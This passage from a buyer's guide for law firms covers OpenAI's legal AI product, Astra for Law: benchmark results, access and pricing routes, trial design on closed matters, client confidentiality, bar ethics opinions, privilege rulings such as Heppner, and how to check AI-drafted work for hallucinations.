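| 6 | Wonder Full | 53.37% | 111 |
| 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.08% | 100 |
| 36 | GPT-6 Astra | 39.42% | 82 |

The top six models scored within five questions of each other, so their order means little. Drozdov and colleagues found the same problem in their earlier ranking, where only two of the 12 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically significant.

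A score of 54.0% would put the September version of Astra for Law sixth, just ahead of Wonder Full. The comparison is rough because the questions and tools differ, but it suggests that the package raised GPT-6 Astra, a middling model for research, to the level of the leaders. GPT-6 Astra had more room to improve than the leaders did, and had ranked below even GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model.

OpenAI claims only that the November version is "a top performer" on this test. The Vals AI leaderboard predates that version by 12 days and does not list Astra for Law. To rank first on the leaderboard, the new version would have to answer at least 117 of the 208 private questions correctly, or 56.25%. A score on the 200 licensed questions would not determine its rank.

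Results also vary widely by field. The average across all models on the leaderboard is 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law. GPT-6 Astra's results range from 77% in health law to 18% in family law, though the family law figure is based on only 22 questions, four of which it answered correctly. Questions that require a model to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of different states, are harder in every field. All 13 models in the paper did worse on them, averaging 20.4% compared with 29.9% on the other questions.

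## Getting access, comparing costs and running a trial

Customers can get Astra for Law through ChatGPT Enterprise or, for selected law firms, Trusted Access. They can also use it in products such as Harvey and Legora once the vendors add it. The table compares these routes with the main alternatives.

| Product or route | Who can use it | What has to happen first | What is known of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
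| Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise | Customers whose request OpenAI approves | A request, then OpenAI's approval | Depends on the customer's agreement |
| Astra for Law through Trusted Access | Selected law firms | OpenAI selects the firm | Depends on the firm's agreement |
| Astra for Law inside Harvey, Legora or similar | The vendor's customers | The vendor adds it to its product | The vendor sets it |
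| Ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | The customer switches it on | The customer's normal rates |
| Anthropic's Claude for Legal | Claude subscribers | The user installs the plugins | Comes with plans at $20 or $100 a month |
| Microsoft's Copilot for Legal | Microsoft Copilot customers | Nothing beyond the Copilot licence | A Copilot licence |

### Requesting access through ChatGPT Enterprise

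A customer's lawyers get access only after OpenAI approves the request, so a firm should keep its existing research tools until it has the approval in writing. It should also ask how OpenAI decides, how long a decision takes, and whether approval covers the whole organisation or a fixed number of lawyers. OpenAI's launch page directs buyers to a legal sales team, so terms are probably negotiable.

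After OpenAI approves access, an organisation may still have to turn Astra for Law on. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra is off by default, and that a workspace owner, meaning someone who controls the organisation's ChatGPT account, has to enable it for everyone or for selected roles. If Astra for Law works the same way, a lawyer might not see it in the menu until an owner does this. An administrator can check which models a member has by looking them up under "Models" and "Test" in the admin console.

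Plugins have their own permissions, which administrators have been able to set by role since 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). For example, a firm could give only its litigators access to the Relativity plugin.

The price depends partly on the customer's agreement. Some Enterprise customers pay with credits, and others pay in dollars for the tokens they use. Under a token agreement, every use costs money, even though the plan offers "virtually unlimited messages". ChatGPT for Word, an add-in released to Enterprise customers the day Astra for Law launched, also charges by the token. A firm should find out which rate applies to Astra for Law and set a usage limit before it gives all its lawyers access.

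This route best suits organisations that already pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. It is also the first one clearly open to in-house legal departments, because OpenAI offered its September access to law firms.

### Trusted Access for law firms

Lewallen names Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham & Watkins and Ropes & Gray among the firms that were developing legal technology with OpenAI at the launch. OpenAI's engineers built tools for some of them, and Riley reports that the work at Ropes & Gray was on deal diligence. These are large firms with well-paid work, and a smaller firm may not get the same attention.

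A firm that already has ChatGPT Enterprise can now request access. One without it could ask OpenAI's legal sales team whether Trusted Access is still open to new firms.

### Harvey, Legora and the programming interface

To build on Astra for Law, outside companies need gpt-6-astra-law, the version for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which had no release date or price at launch. Artificial Analysis labels some charts "No publicly available API", but not its cost chart. The firm gives a cost for Astra for Law but not for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, so the label probably refers to the Meta model. This is only a hint that the API version may have become available since launch, and developers would need to check with OpenAI.

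A firm that already uses Harvey or Legora would avoid training its lawyers on another program. It should still ask which model it would be using and at what effort setting. Both companies also use the general GPT-6 Astra, so a subscription to either does not guarantee Astra for Law.

OpenAI Marketplace, which opened as a beta on 29 September, lets eligible enterprise customers spend part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from participating partners. The customer signs a contract with the partner, which also sends the invoice. OpenAI decides eligibility for each customer, product and purchase, so a firm has to ask whether its vendor qualifies.

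The API also matters to firms that want to offer clients their own tool, because OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling ChatGPT access or using ChatGPT to power third-party services.

Connecting a program to ChatGPT is different from running Astra for Law inside it. OpenAI announced 26 plugins at launch but named only four of the companies behind them. In *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) reported getting no answer to a request for the full list and compiled a partial one from vendors' emails. It includes NetDocuments, which stores documents, Ironclad, which manages contracts, and Laurel, which records lawyers' time. A buyer whose software is not on that list can ask the vendor whether it has a plugin.

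### The main alternatives

#### Ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra

The general model is the simplest alternative for a ChatGPT Enterprise customer because it needs no separate approval from OpenAI. It is available as a preview in the desktop versions of Codex and ChatGPT Work, where it creates documents and uses other programs. It is not available in the regular chat window, where the most capable option still runs on GPT-6 Astra. A firm that tests "Astra" there is testing an older model than the one that came second on Harvey LAB-AA.

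A firm can reproduce part of Astra for Law by adding its own legal instructions and the CourtListener plugin to the general model. Many organisations have kept such instructions in custom GPTs (saved versions of ChatGPT set up for one purpose), but OpenAI is retiring these. Affected Enterprise customers have been unable to create new ones since 26 October, and the standard retirement date for existing ones is 11 December 2026. A firm that depends on them needs to move its instructions to plugins.

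#### Claude for Legal

Anthropic released its legal product in May 2026, with 12 plugins for practice areas and more than 20 connectors to other software. The plugins come with the $20 and $100 monthly plans, according to *Claude for Legal* (Hassid, 2026), a newsletter for people who use AI at work. The contract plugin rates a non-disclosure agreement green, yellow or red and writes out the changes to request. Its setup includes an option for non-lawyers.

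For a sole practitioner or small business, the best reasons to choose it are the low price and immediate access. An individual can try it the same day, while Astra for Law is available only to organisations that have ChatGPT Enterprise and whose request for access is approved. The evidence on quality is mixed, because Anthropic's models are near the top in legal research but well behind OpenAI's on Harvey LAB-AA.

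#### Copilot for Legal

Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October 2026 and made it available to Copilot customers worldwide the same day. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) points out that the product's main advantage is that lawyers already work in Word. It has more than 20 legal skills. When it redlines an agreement, the model determines how a clause should change, and Word makes the edit as an ordinary tracked change that keeps the formatting. Copilot for Legal can also draft from approved precedents that a firm stores in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system.

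Microsoft has published no results for Copilot for Legal on an independent legal benchmark, so a buyer cannot use test scores to compare it with Astra for Law. A firm that mostly negotiates contracts in Word still has good reason to include Copilot for Legal in a trial.

### Whether the model or the software matters more

Legal software companies argue that the model is only a small part of a useful product. A lawyer also needs the right precedents, the client's preferences, the history of the matter and a way to check the work. In the customer story OpenAI published in September, Harvey describes a panel in which lawyers record preferences, such as numbered lists or issues colour-coded by priority. The system applies them to later drafts. Someone would still have to supply these preferences to a stronger model.

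Some evidence supports this view, including Harvey's gains from training Kimi K3. Specialist products also scored slightly higher overall than ChatGPT in Vals AI's October 2025 study of legal research, according to a report reposted by Xira.

The opposing argument is that general models improve fast enough to soon overtake what a vendor has built. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra and scored much higher on Harvey LAB-AA at less than half the cost per task ($6.35 instead of $13.67). Few software companies could match that improvement by redesigning a workflow.

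The big platforms also increasingly offer the same connections. Ambrogi observes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all follow essentially the same plan of legal skills plus connectors. Harvey, Legora, Relativity, Everlaw and iManage have arrangements with both OpenAI and Microsoft, so these connections give a buyer little reason to choose OpenAI over Microsoft or the reverse.

Both arguments can be right, because a firm's playbooks, precedents and preferences keep their value when it changes models, while a product chosen for having the best model may lose that advantage within weeks. It is therefore sensible to keep the firm's material in a form that other products can read and to avoid a long contract that ties the firm to one model.

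### What a task costs

Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost of running each model on a Harvey LAB-AA task. Dividing it by the headline score gives the cost of each fully passed task:

**Astra for Law: $7.33 ÷ 0.208 ≈ $35**

The table does the same for several other systems. Its last column shows the estimated number of criteria each system misses on a typical 55-criterion rubric.

| System | Cost per task | Score | Cost per fully passed task | Criteria missed per document |
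|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | $7.33 | 20.8% | $35 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | $6.35 | 15.0% | $42 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | $3.86 | 13.3% | $29 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | $2.49 | 8.1% | $31 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (Max) | $1.92 | 11.1% | $17 | 4.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | $3.43 | 8.9% | $39 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | $39.84 | 7.2% | $553 | 5.0 |

On this measure, Astra for Law is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort but more expensive than the same model at high or medium effort. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, costs half as much per fully passed task.

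These figures cover only the model's input and output text, not subscriptions, other vendors' software or any separate charge for searching the legal index. ChatGPT Enterprise customers may pay different rates.

#### Why lawyers' time changes the comparison

The cost per passed task is of little use to a firm because a lawyer has to read every document to find out which ones are complete, and that time costs far more than the model. Hassid puts the average US lawyer's billing rate at $349 an hour, so two hours of review cost $698, about 95 times what Astra for Law costs to run.

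Failed documents are also worth something, because a lawyer can repair them. The more useful figure is the cost of a finished document:

**Cost of a finished document = cost of the run + (hours of review and repair × hourly rate)**

GPT-6.2 Sol costs $5.41 less per task than Astra for Law, a saving that covers 56 seconds of a lawyer's time. But Sol misses about 1.6 more criteria per document. If finding and fixing each extra omission takes more than about 35 seconds, as it surely does for most omissions in a legal memo, Astra for Law is cheaper overall.

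Astra for Law costs 98 cents more per task than GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and misses about 0.3 fewer criteria. That difference in missed criteria is too small for a test of 120 tasks to measure reliably. A firm would have to test the legal package on its own work to find out whether it saves any time.

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the most expensive system to run, could still be the cheapest overall if its drafts saved lawyers enough time. It costs $32.51 more per task than Astra for Law, which is less than the cost of six minutes of a lawyer's time. Its score on this test gives no reason to expect that saving, but a firm whose work differs from the test tasks could check.

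### Early users' results

The most detailed early report comes from Legora, which used GPT-6 Astra, not Astra for Law, to check a set of draft accounts. The task, a financial-statement tie-out, was to compare every figure in the drafts with trial balances, a consolidation schedule and the previous year's accounts. Artificial Lawyer reports that Legora's agent went through 41 documents in one run, within minutes, and found all four planted errors, including a £500,000 gap in the revenue note. It also completed about 50 more checks than it had with the previous model, without getting wrong any that the earlier model had got right.

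Four planted errors are too few to show how reliable the agent is. An agent that misses a fifth of all errors would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). A firm would also want to know how many false alarms the agent raised, because a lawyer has to investigate each one.

The change of model improved performance by nearly 40% on the accounts workflow, but by an average of only about 3% across all the tasks in Legora's own benchmark. Artificial Lawyer says the accounts work involved numbers more than complex legal text. A firm that judged GPT-6 Astra by that workflow alone would expect far too much of it on other tasks.

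Microsoft's report covers more people but offers less evidence about quality. Ambrogi writes that more than 1,800 users of Microsoft's earlier Legal Agent generated nearly 100,000 edits in six months and kept roughly seven in ten. That is about 55 edits per user, which a lawyer could reach in a few contracts. An edit that a user kept may still be wrong, and the retention rate doesn't account for clauses the tool should have changed but didn't.

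One of Microsoft's own lawyers said a review that might initially take an hour can often take several minutes. The law firm Clyde & Co said adoption of Copilot was approaching 90%. Another firm can't tell from these claims how much time it would save, because the lawyer's figure is one person's estimate and the adoption rate only measures how many people use the software.

### Controlled studies of lawyers' work with AI

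A randomized trial compares similar people doing the same work with and without AI, so it can measure how much time the AI saves. The published legal trials used law students and older models.

The first of these, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned 60 law students to do four legal tasks with or without GPT-4: drafting a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. The researchers recorded the time taken and marked the work without knowing who had used AI. Students worked faster with GPT-4 on every task, saving between about 12% of the time on the memo and 32% on the contract. Quality improved only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained the most.

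Schwarcz and other colleagues followed this with *AI-Powered Lawyering* in 2025. In their trial, 127 law students worked on six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity, which combines quality with speed, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

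Students who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview produced more. This supports OpenAI's decision to give Astra for Law a legal index, although Vincent AI is another company's product.

Neither trial shows how much time a partner would save. A memo that a student finishes faster may take the partner longer to check.

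People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but a law firm will still get a more reliable measure by timing its reviewers than by asking them how much time they saved.

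### A trial on closed matters

Closed matters are good test material because a firm already knows how they turned out. For example, if the other side raised a problem the deal team had missed, the firm can check whether the system finds it. The firm should settle the confidentiality questions before it uploads anything, since a closed file still contains a client's information.

#### Choosing the tasks

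The tasks should reflect the work the firm would give the system. A simple way to choose them is to list the last year's matters in a practice area and draw from the list at random. If partners choose the matters, they may pick memorable ones that are much harder than usual, or easy ones that show the product at its best.

For each matter, someone has to reconstruct the folder as it stood when the associate began the job. They must remove the finished memo and any later emails that discuss its conclusions.

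Litigation needs extra care because the court's decision in a closed case may already be in the legal index. Astra for Law could find the decision and appear to have predicted the result. Matters that settled and transactions with no published record avoid this problem.

#### Writing the criteria first

Two lawyers who know the matter should write the criteria before anyone sees a draft. Otherwise they may reward whatever the first system happened to include. Ten to twenty criteria are probably enough for a firm's own purposes, and Harvey's public tasks provide examples of how to word them.

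The firm should separate serious criteria from minor ones, such as formatting. Markers should also keep a separate count of false statements.

#### Producing the drafts

Every system should get the same folder and the same instruction. The firm should record the date, model and effort setting, and keep the first draft from each run. If staff rerun a task because the first answer looks poor, they give that system an advantage over the others.

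The most useful comparison is between Astra for Law, GPT-6.2 Astra and the firm's current method. The difference between the two OpenAI systems shows what the legal package adds. Staff should test each product in the form that lawyers would use. OpenAI's terms prohibit automatically extracting data from ChatGPT, so staff should run the tasks there by hand unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

#### Marking without knowing the source

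An assistant who isn't marking the drafts should remove product names and file details, put the drafts into one format and give each a random code. The firm can include the associate's original memo among them to see how often its own lawyers meet the criteria, which is probably less than 100% of the time.

Two lawyers then mark each draft separately, and a third settles their disagreements. If the two often disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably unclear, and it would be safer to drop the criterion for every system than argue over it draft by draft.

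#### Recording the review time

The trial should measure the time from when a lawyer opens the draft to when the lawyer would be willing to send it out, including time spent checking sources and making corrections. Someone else should then look for remaining serious errors, because a lawyer can finish quickly by reviewing carelessly.

Lawyers can review the drafts in pairs. On the first matter, one reviews the draft from Astra for Law and the other reviews the draft from GPT-6.2 Astra. They swap systems on the next matter, so that one lawyer's faster reading does not skew the results in favour of one product. Each lawyer should review only one draft per matter, because the second would go faster whichever system wrote it.

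#### How many matters to use

A firm should not try to repeat the Harvey LAB-AA ranking by counting perfect documents. With a separate set of tasks for each system, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level would require:

**7.85 × (0.208 × 0.792 + 0.150 × 0.850) ÷ 0.058² ≈ 680 tasks per system**

The unrounded scores give 675. The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of certainty, (1.96 + 0.84)². If both systems worked on the same tasks and their pass/fail results differed on 10% of them, about 230 tasks would be enough, which is still more than most firms could mark.

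Errors and hours give much more information per matter, because they distinguish a draft with one omission from a draft with ten. When both systems work on the same matters, the approximate number needed is:

**Number of matters = 7.85 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²**

Here *d* is the smallest average difference that the firm wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across matters. If the firm wants to detect an average saving of half an hour per document, and the differences have a standard deviation of one hour, it needs about 31 matters. It would need the same number to detect an average difference of 1.5 errors per document if the standard deviation were three errors.

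Ten matters are enough for a first estimate of *s*. If the differences vary widely, the firm can add matters or accept that it will detect only a large saving.

A trial of this size would not detect a gap as small as the one on Harvey LAB-AA, where Astra for Law misses about 0.3 fewer criteria per document than GPT-6.2 Astra. Detecting that gap would take about 650 matters, assuming a standard deviation of three criteria. But the trial can still show whether the legal package saves enough time to justify a higher price.

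Lawyers' time will account for most of the trial's cost. Running 31 matters through Astra for Law and GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $424 at the Artificial Analysis rates. Reviewing the 62 drafts at two hours each would take 124 hours and cost about $43,000 at $349 an hour, not counting time spent writing criteria and marking.

The firm should decide in advance what result would persuade it to buy. It might require that the product save at least half an hour per document on average, with no increase in the serious errors left after review. It should also keep about ten of the matters, with their criteria, to rerun whenever OpenAI changes the underlying model. Ten are too few to measure a small improvement, but they could show that a new version is much worse at something the firm relies on.

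## Protecting client information and checking the work

Lawyers owe confidentiality to former clients as well as current ones, so even to test Astra for Law on closed matters, they need to know what OpenAI does with the data.

### What OpenAI keeps and who can read it

OpenAI may use chats and uploaded files from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off, as Walther explains in *Practical AI for Texas Lawyers*. On ChatGPT Enterprise, it does not train on customers' content by default. The API has the same default, according to *Where your legal AI data actually goes*, a comparison by the legal AI vendor Vaquill AI.

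| Product | Training on customer data | How long OpenAI keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No, by default | Until someone deletes the chat, or for a period the customer sets (at least 90 days) |
| API | No, by default | Usually up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse; no retention for customers with OpenAI's approval |

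The zero data retention that OpenAI offered eligible firms at launch applies only to the API. Lawyers who use Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise leave a record of every chat. According to terms quoted by the newsletter The Ledger, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the chat longer or it needs the data to prevent harm. Even under the shortest retention policy, a chat that nobody deletes by hand could last about 120 days, including the time OpenAI takes to remove it.

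The shortest retention period can be the wrong choice, because a client who expects a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve relevant documents, which can include chats. Courts can also override a vendor's deletion schedule. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Spellbook, which sells contract software, points out. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

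OpenAI excludes ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review "by default", which leaves room for exceptions. For comparison, Anthropic's *Using Claude for legal work* explains that a small group of Anthropic staff can read content that an automated safety system has flagged, and that some customers can retrieve a log of every such reading. A firm should ask OpenAI what can trigger a review, who carries it out and whether the customer finds out.

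The customer's own administrators can also view, export and delete members' conversations. That is normal for a workplace system, but an in-house lawyer investigating the IT department should not do that work in a workspace the IT department runs.

OpenAI encrypts stored data, and customers can control their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Encryption helps protect stored files if someone steals them, but OpenAI's systems still have access to the text while processing it, because the model has to read the document.

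### Keeping client matters apart

A large firm may act for two companies that are bidding for the same business. It normally sets permissions in its document store to keep each team out of the other's files, a separation known as an ethical wall. Connecting that store to ChatGPT adds several more permissions, and the firm has to set each one to keep the same separation.

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an administrator decides which members can use an app (the software connection inside a plugin), but the outside account that a member connects determines which files the app can reach. Further settings control what the app may do and when ChatGPT must ask first. Installing a plugin and granting access to its app are also separate decisions, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

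Some apps sync content into ChatGPT in advance so that it can search faster. OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from the synced copy. An administrator who blocks live searches of a bidder's files could therefore leave the synced files available without realizing it.

Shared agents carry a similar risk. When a lawyer runs an agent in ChatGPT, it can use that lawyer's own connection to the document store. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent in the messaging program Slack generally uses a shared connection or one set up by its builder, because Slack cannot pause the run for each user to sign in. If the builder can open both bidders' files, a colleague barred from seeing one bidder's files might get them by asking the agent.

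A firm can test all this with a dummy document. An administrator puts a unique phrase in it, places it behind the wall and searches for the phrase from an account that should not have access. The test should cover live search, synced content, every shared agent and ChatGPT's memory feature, which can carry details from one conversation into another.

Plugins also send information out. Searching an outside database gives its operator the search terms, which may reveal the client's identity or legal theory. A lawyer working on a secret takeover should leave the companies' names out of such searches.

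Even if the product is secure, a protective order, a non-disclosure agreement, data-room terms or a client's own guidelines may forbid an upload. Carahsoft, which sells software to government agencies, publishes a contract form for OpenAI's services in which the customer promises that it has all the rights and permissions it needs for whatever it enters.

### What the American Bar Association advises

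The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state makes and enforces its own rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's models. It applies lawyers' existing duties to AI: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and reasonable fees.

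The committee's strictest confidentiality advice concerns "self-learning" tools, which may reuse one person's input when answering someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what could be disclosed and how others might use it against the client.

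ChatGPT Enterprise probably falls outside that category as long as training stays off. Guidance from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, supports this reading. It sorts AI tools into public, consumer, business and enterprise types. Under the guidance, business and enterprise tools should have training off by default and a contractual promise not to train on customer data. The lawyer still has to read the terms or consult someone who understands them. The ABA committee also warned that a tool can leak information between matters even when only one firm uses it, which is another reason to test ethical walls.

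Lawyers do not have to tell clients about every use of AI. The committee said they must disclose it if the client asks, if the client's guidelines require it, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. A firm that relies on Astra for Law to value a settlement should therefore tell the client.

The committee said that the amount of checking competence requires depends on the tool and the task. For example, it said a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. A trial on closed matters can provide this sort of evidence, but only for the kind of work and the model version that the firm tested.

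The sample has to be large enough to rule out an error rate the firm can't accept. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen documents, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. If 60 summaries have no errors, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 50 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000. A firm may accept that in a first sort of low-value contracts, but not in a report a buyer will rely on.

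Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend working. In the committee's example, a lawyer who takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the information for a pleading can bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

The Texas ethics committee gave broadly similar advice in Opinion 705 in February 2025. Many firms have yet to put such advice into a policy. Polygraf AI's *Securing AI in Legal* reports that 43% of firms have no AI policy and no plans for one, although Polygraf sells products to fill that gap.

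### Whether exchanges with an AI system are privileged

A firm may meet its duty of confidentiality and still have to hand its chats to the other side in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine could prevent that. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of expected litigation.

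#### United States v. Heppner

Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner with defrauding investors, including the listed company GWG Holdings. Before his arrest, Heppner used the public version of Anthropic's Claude to produce 31 documents about his legal exposure, possible defences and strategy. He gave Claude information he had learned from his lawyers, but they had not told him to use the tool. After agents seized the documents, he argued that both protections covered them.

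Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected both arguments on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). The documents lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege, and probably all of them, as Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* sets out:

- **A communication between client and lawyer.** Claude is not a lawyer.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
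- **The purpose of obtaining legal advice.** Heppner meant to discuss the documents with his lawyers, but he had used Claude on his own initiative. Sending them the results later did not make the documents privileged.

The work-product argument failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes the common claim that any use of AI now waives privilege. The law firm points out that Rakoff applied traditional principles that do not depend on the technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several situations he left open: a lawyer's own use of AI, a tool that is not open to the public, a provider with a different privacy policy, and a client who uses AI because a lawyer said to. A lawyer using Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise would differ from Heppner on the first three.

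#### The Michigan ruling and the dispute over Heppner

On the day Rakoff first ruled, a federal court in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The cases were different, although AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes the Michigan ruling as the opposite conclusion. The Michigan litigant had no lawyer and was preparing the case alone, and the dispute concerned work product. A person usually loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that the opponent will get it. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so typing into it did not count as disclosure to an opponent.

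Commentators disagree about whether a chatbot is more like a tool or a person. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's decision on privilege and treats someone who asks Claude for a defence strategy as consulting an outsider. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), Curl and Kshirsagar call the decision flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. They worry about people who can get legal help more easily with AI.

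The translator example is a good objection to reading the case broadly, because a translation helps a client talk to a lawyer, whereas Heppner asked Claude for the analysis itself. Rakoff's reasoning is weaker where it relies on the privacy policy. Email providers also reserve the right to give data to the authorities, yet courts still treat emailed legal advice as privileged.

Neither ruling binds other courts. The table shows how they apply to the most common situations.

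| Who uses the AI system | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A client with a lawyer, acting alone on a personal account | No protection under *Heppner* |
| A litigant without a lawyer, preparing a case | Work-product protection under *Warner* |
| A client following a lawyer's instructions | Open, though Rakoff suggested that the AI system might then resemble a lawyer's agent |
| A lawyer preparing a case in an enterprise product | Open after *Heppner*, with a much stronger argument for protection |

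An earlier case supports the last row. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT were work product, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking.

Firms should warn clients at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a personal chatbot or paste a lawyer's advice into one. If it would be useful for a client to help with the case using AI, the lawyer should instruct the client in writing and provide an enterprise account. In-house lawyers should keep legal work and business questions in separate chats, since privilege does not cover ordinary business advice.

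### Why 0.03 hallucinations per task is not enough

Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task on Harvey LAB-AA, which is very good. But that average is based on only three or four hallucinations, so the true rate on similar work could be anywhere from under 0.01 to about 0.08. Even at 0.03, a firm that used it to produce 100 similar documents would have about a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of at least one material hallucination.

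The figure also covers only errors about the supplied documents, not invented cases or misstatements of the law.

Artificial Analysis tests memory separately, with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. This figure excludes the questions it answered correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. If the model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, for example, it would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and avoid a wrong answer on the remaining 16.

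The 59% figure is for the general model working from memory. Astra for Law can search for legal sources, so it should guess less often. But the same model writes the answers, and it may still rely on memory when it does not search or when the index has no answer. This is most likely with questions about foreign law, an unpublished decision or a passage in a treatise.

An answer can also cite a real source that does not support it, so a working link proves only that the source exists. Magesh and colleagues called such answers "misgrounded" in their study of 2024 Westlaw and Lexis tools.

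Small risks add up over a long document. If each citation had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 20 citations would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one citation error (1 − 0.99^20).

### How to check a draft

Before reading the draft, the reviewer should write down the issues the work ought to cover, because a fluent memo can seem to cover every issue even when it doesn't.

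| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Open every cited authority and read the part that the draft relies on | An invented case, a wrong citation, or a real case that does not support the point |
| Compare each quotation with the original, word for word | Altered wording, or words from another source |
| Look up each case in a citator and each statute in its current version | Law that a court has overturned or a legislature has changed |
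| Trace each fact, date and amount to a page in the file | A false statement about the client's documents |
| Compare the draft with the reviewer's own list of issues | An omission |

The reviewer should open the cited authorities in a legal database or on a court's website rather than rely on the model to confirm that they are real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it wrongly said they were.

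The reviewer also has to read beyond the quoted sentence, because it may come from a dissent or from a passage in which the court describes an argument before rejecting it. The reviewer has to check whether the decision is binding, too.

The firm needs KeyCite, Shepard's or a similar service for the citator check. A case with a warning may still be usable, because a higher court may have reversed it on a different point from the one the lawyer is citing. The lawyer has to read the later decision to find out.

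It helps to tell Astra for Law in advance to give a document name and page for each fact. The reviewer can then go straight to the page, although the reference may be wrong. The reviewer also needs to recalculate totals from the original figures, because a sum can be wrong even if every number in it is right.

A second AI model can help by flagging suspicious passages or suggesting missing issues. The reviewer should add these to the list of things to check but still do every other check, because two models may miss the same thing.

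#### A short example

The trucking company with the two broken trailers wants to know whether it can stop paying under its lease. Suppose a system produced this passage:

> Under Virginia Code § 8.2A-407, the client's promises became "irrevocable and unconditional" when it signed the lease. *C & J Vantage Leasing Co. v. Wolfe* settles the point for Virginia courts. The client must therefore pay the full $132,000 due under the lease.

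The conclusion that the client must keep paying is right and both authorities exist, so a reviewer who only clicked on the links would approve the work.

The draft misquotes the statute, which uses the words "irrevocable and independent". "Unconditional" comes from the lease. Reading the whole section reveals a more serious mistake. The draft makes the promises irrevocable when the lessee signs, but under the statute they become irrevocable when the lessee accepts the goods.

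Opening *C & J Vantage* shows that it is an Iowa decision, so it cannot settle the point for Virginia courts.

The total due is also wrong. It should be $264,000, but the draft counted only one trailer.

The reviewer's list of issues should also have included the manufacturer's warranty. The passage does not mention that the client can make a warranty claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy, or that there may be a deadline. None of the other checks would have caught this omission, and the client could lose the whole claim because of it.

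### Invented citations and court sanctions

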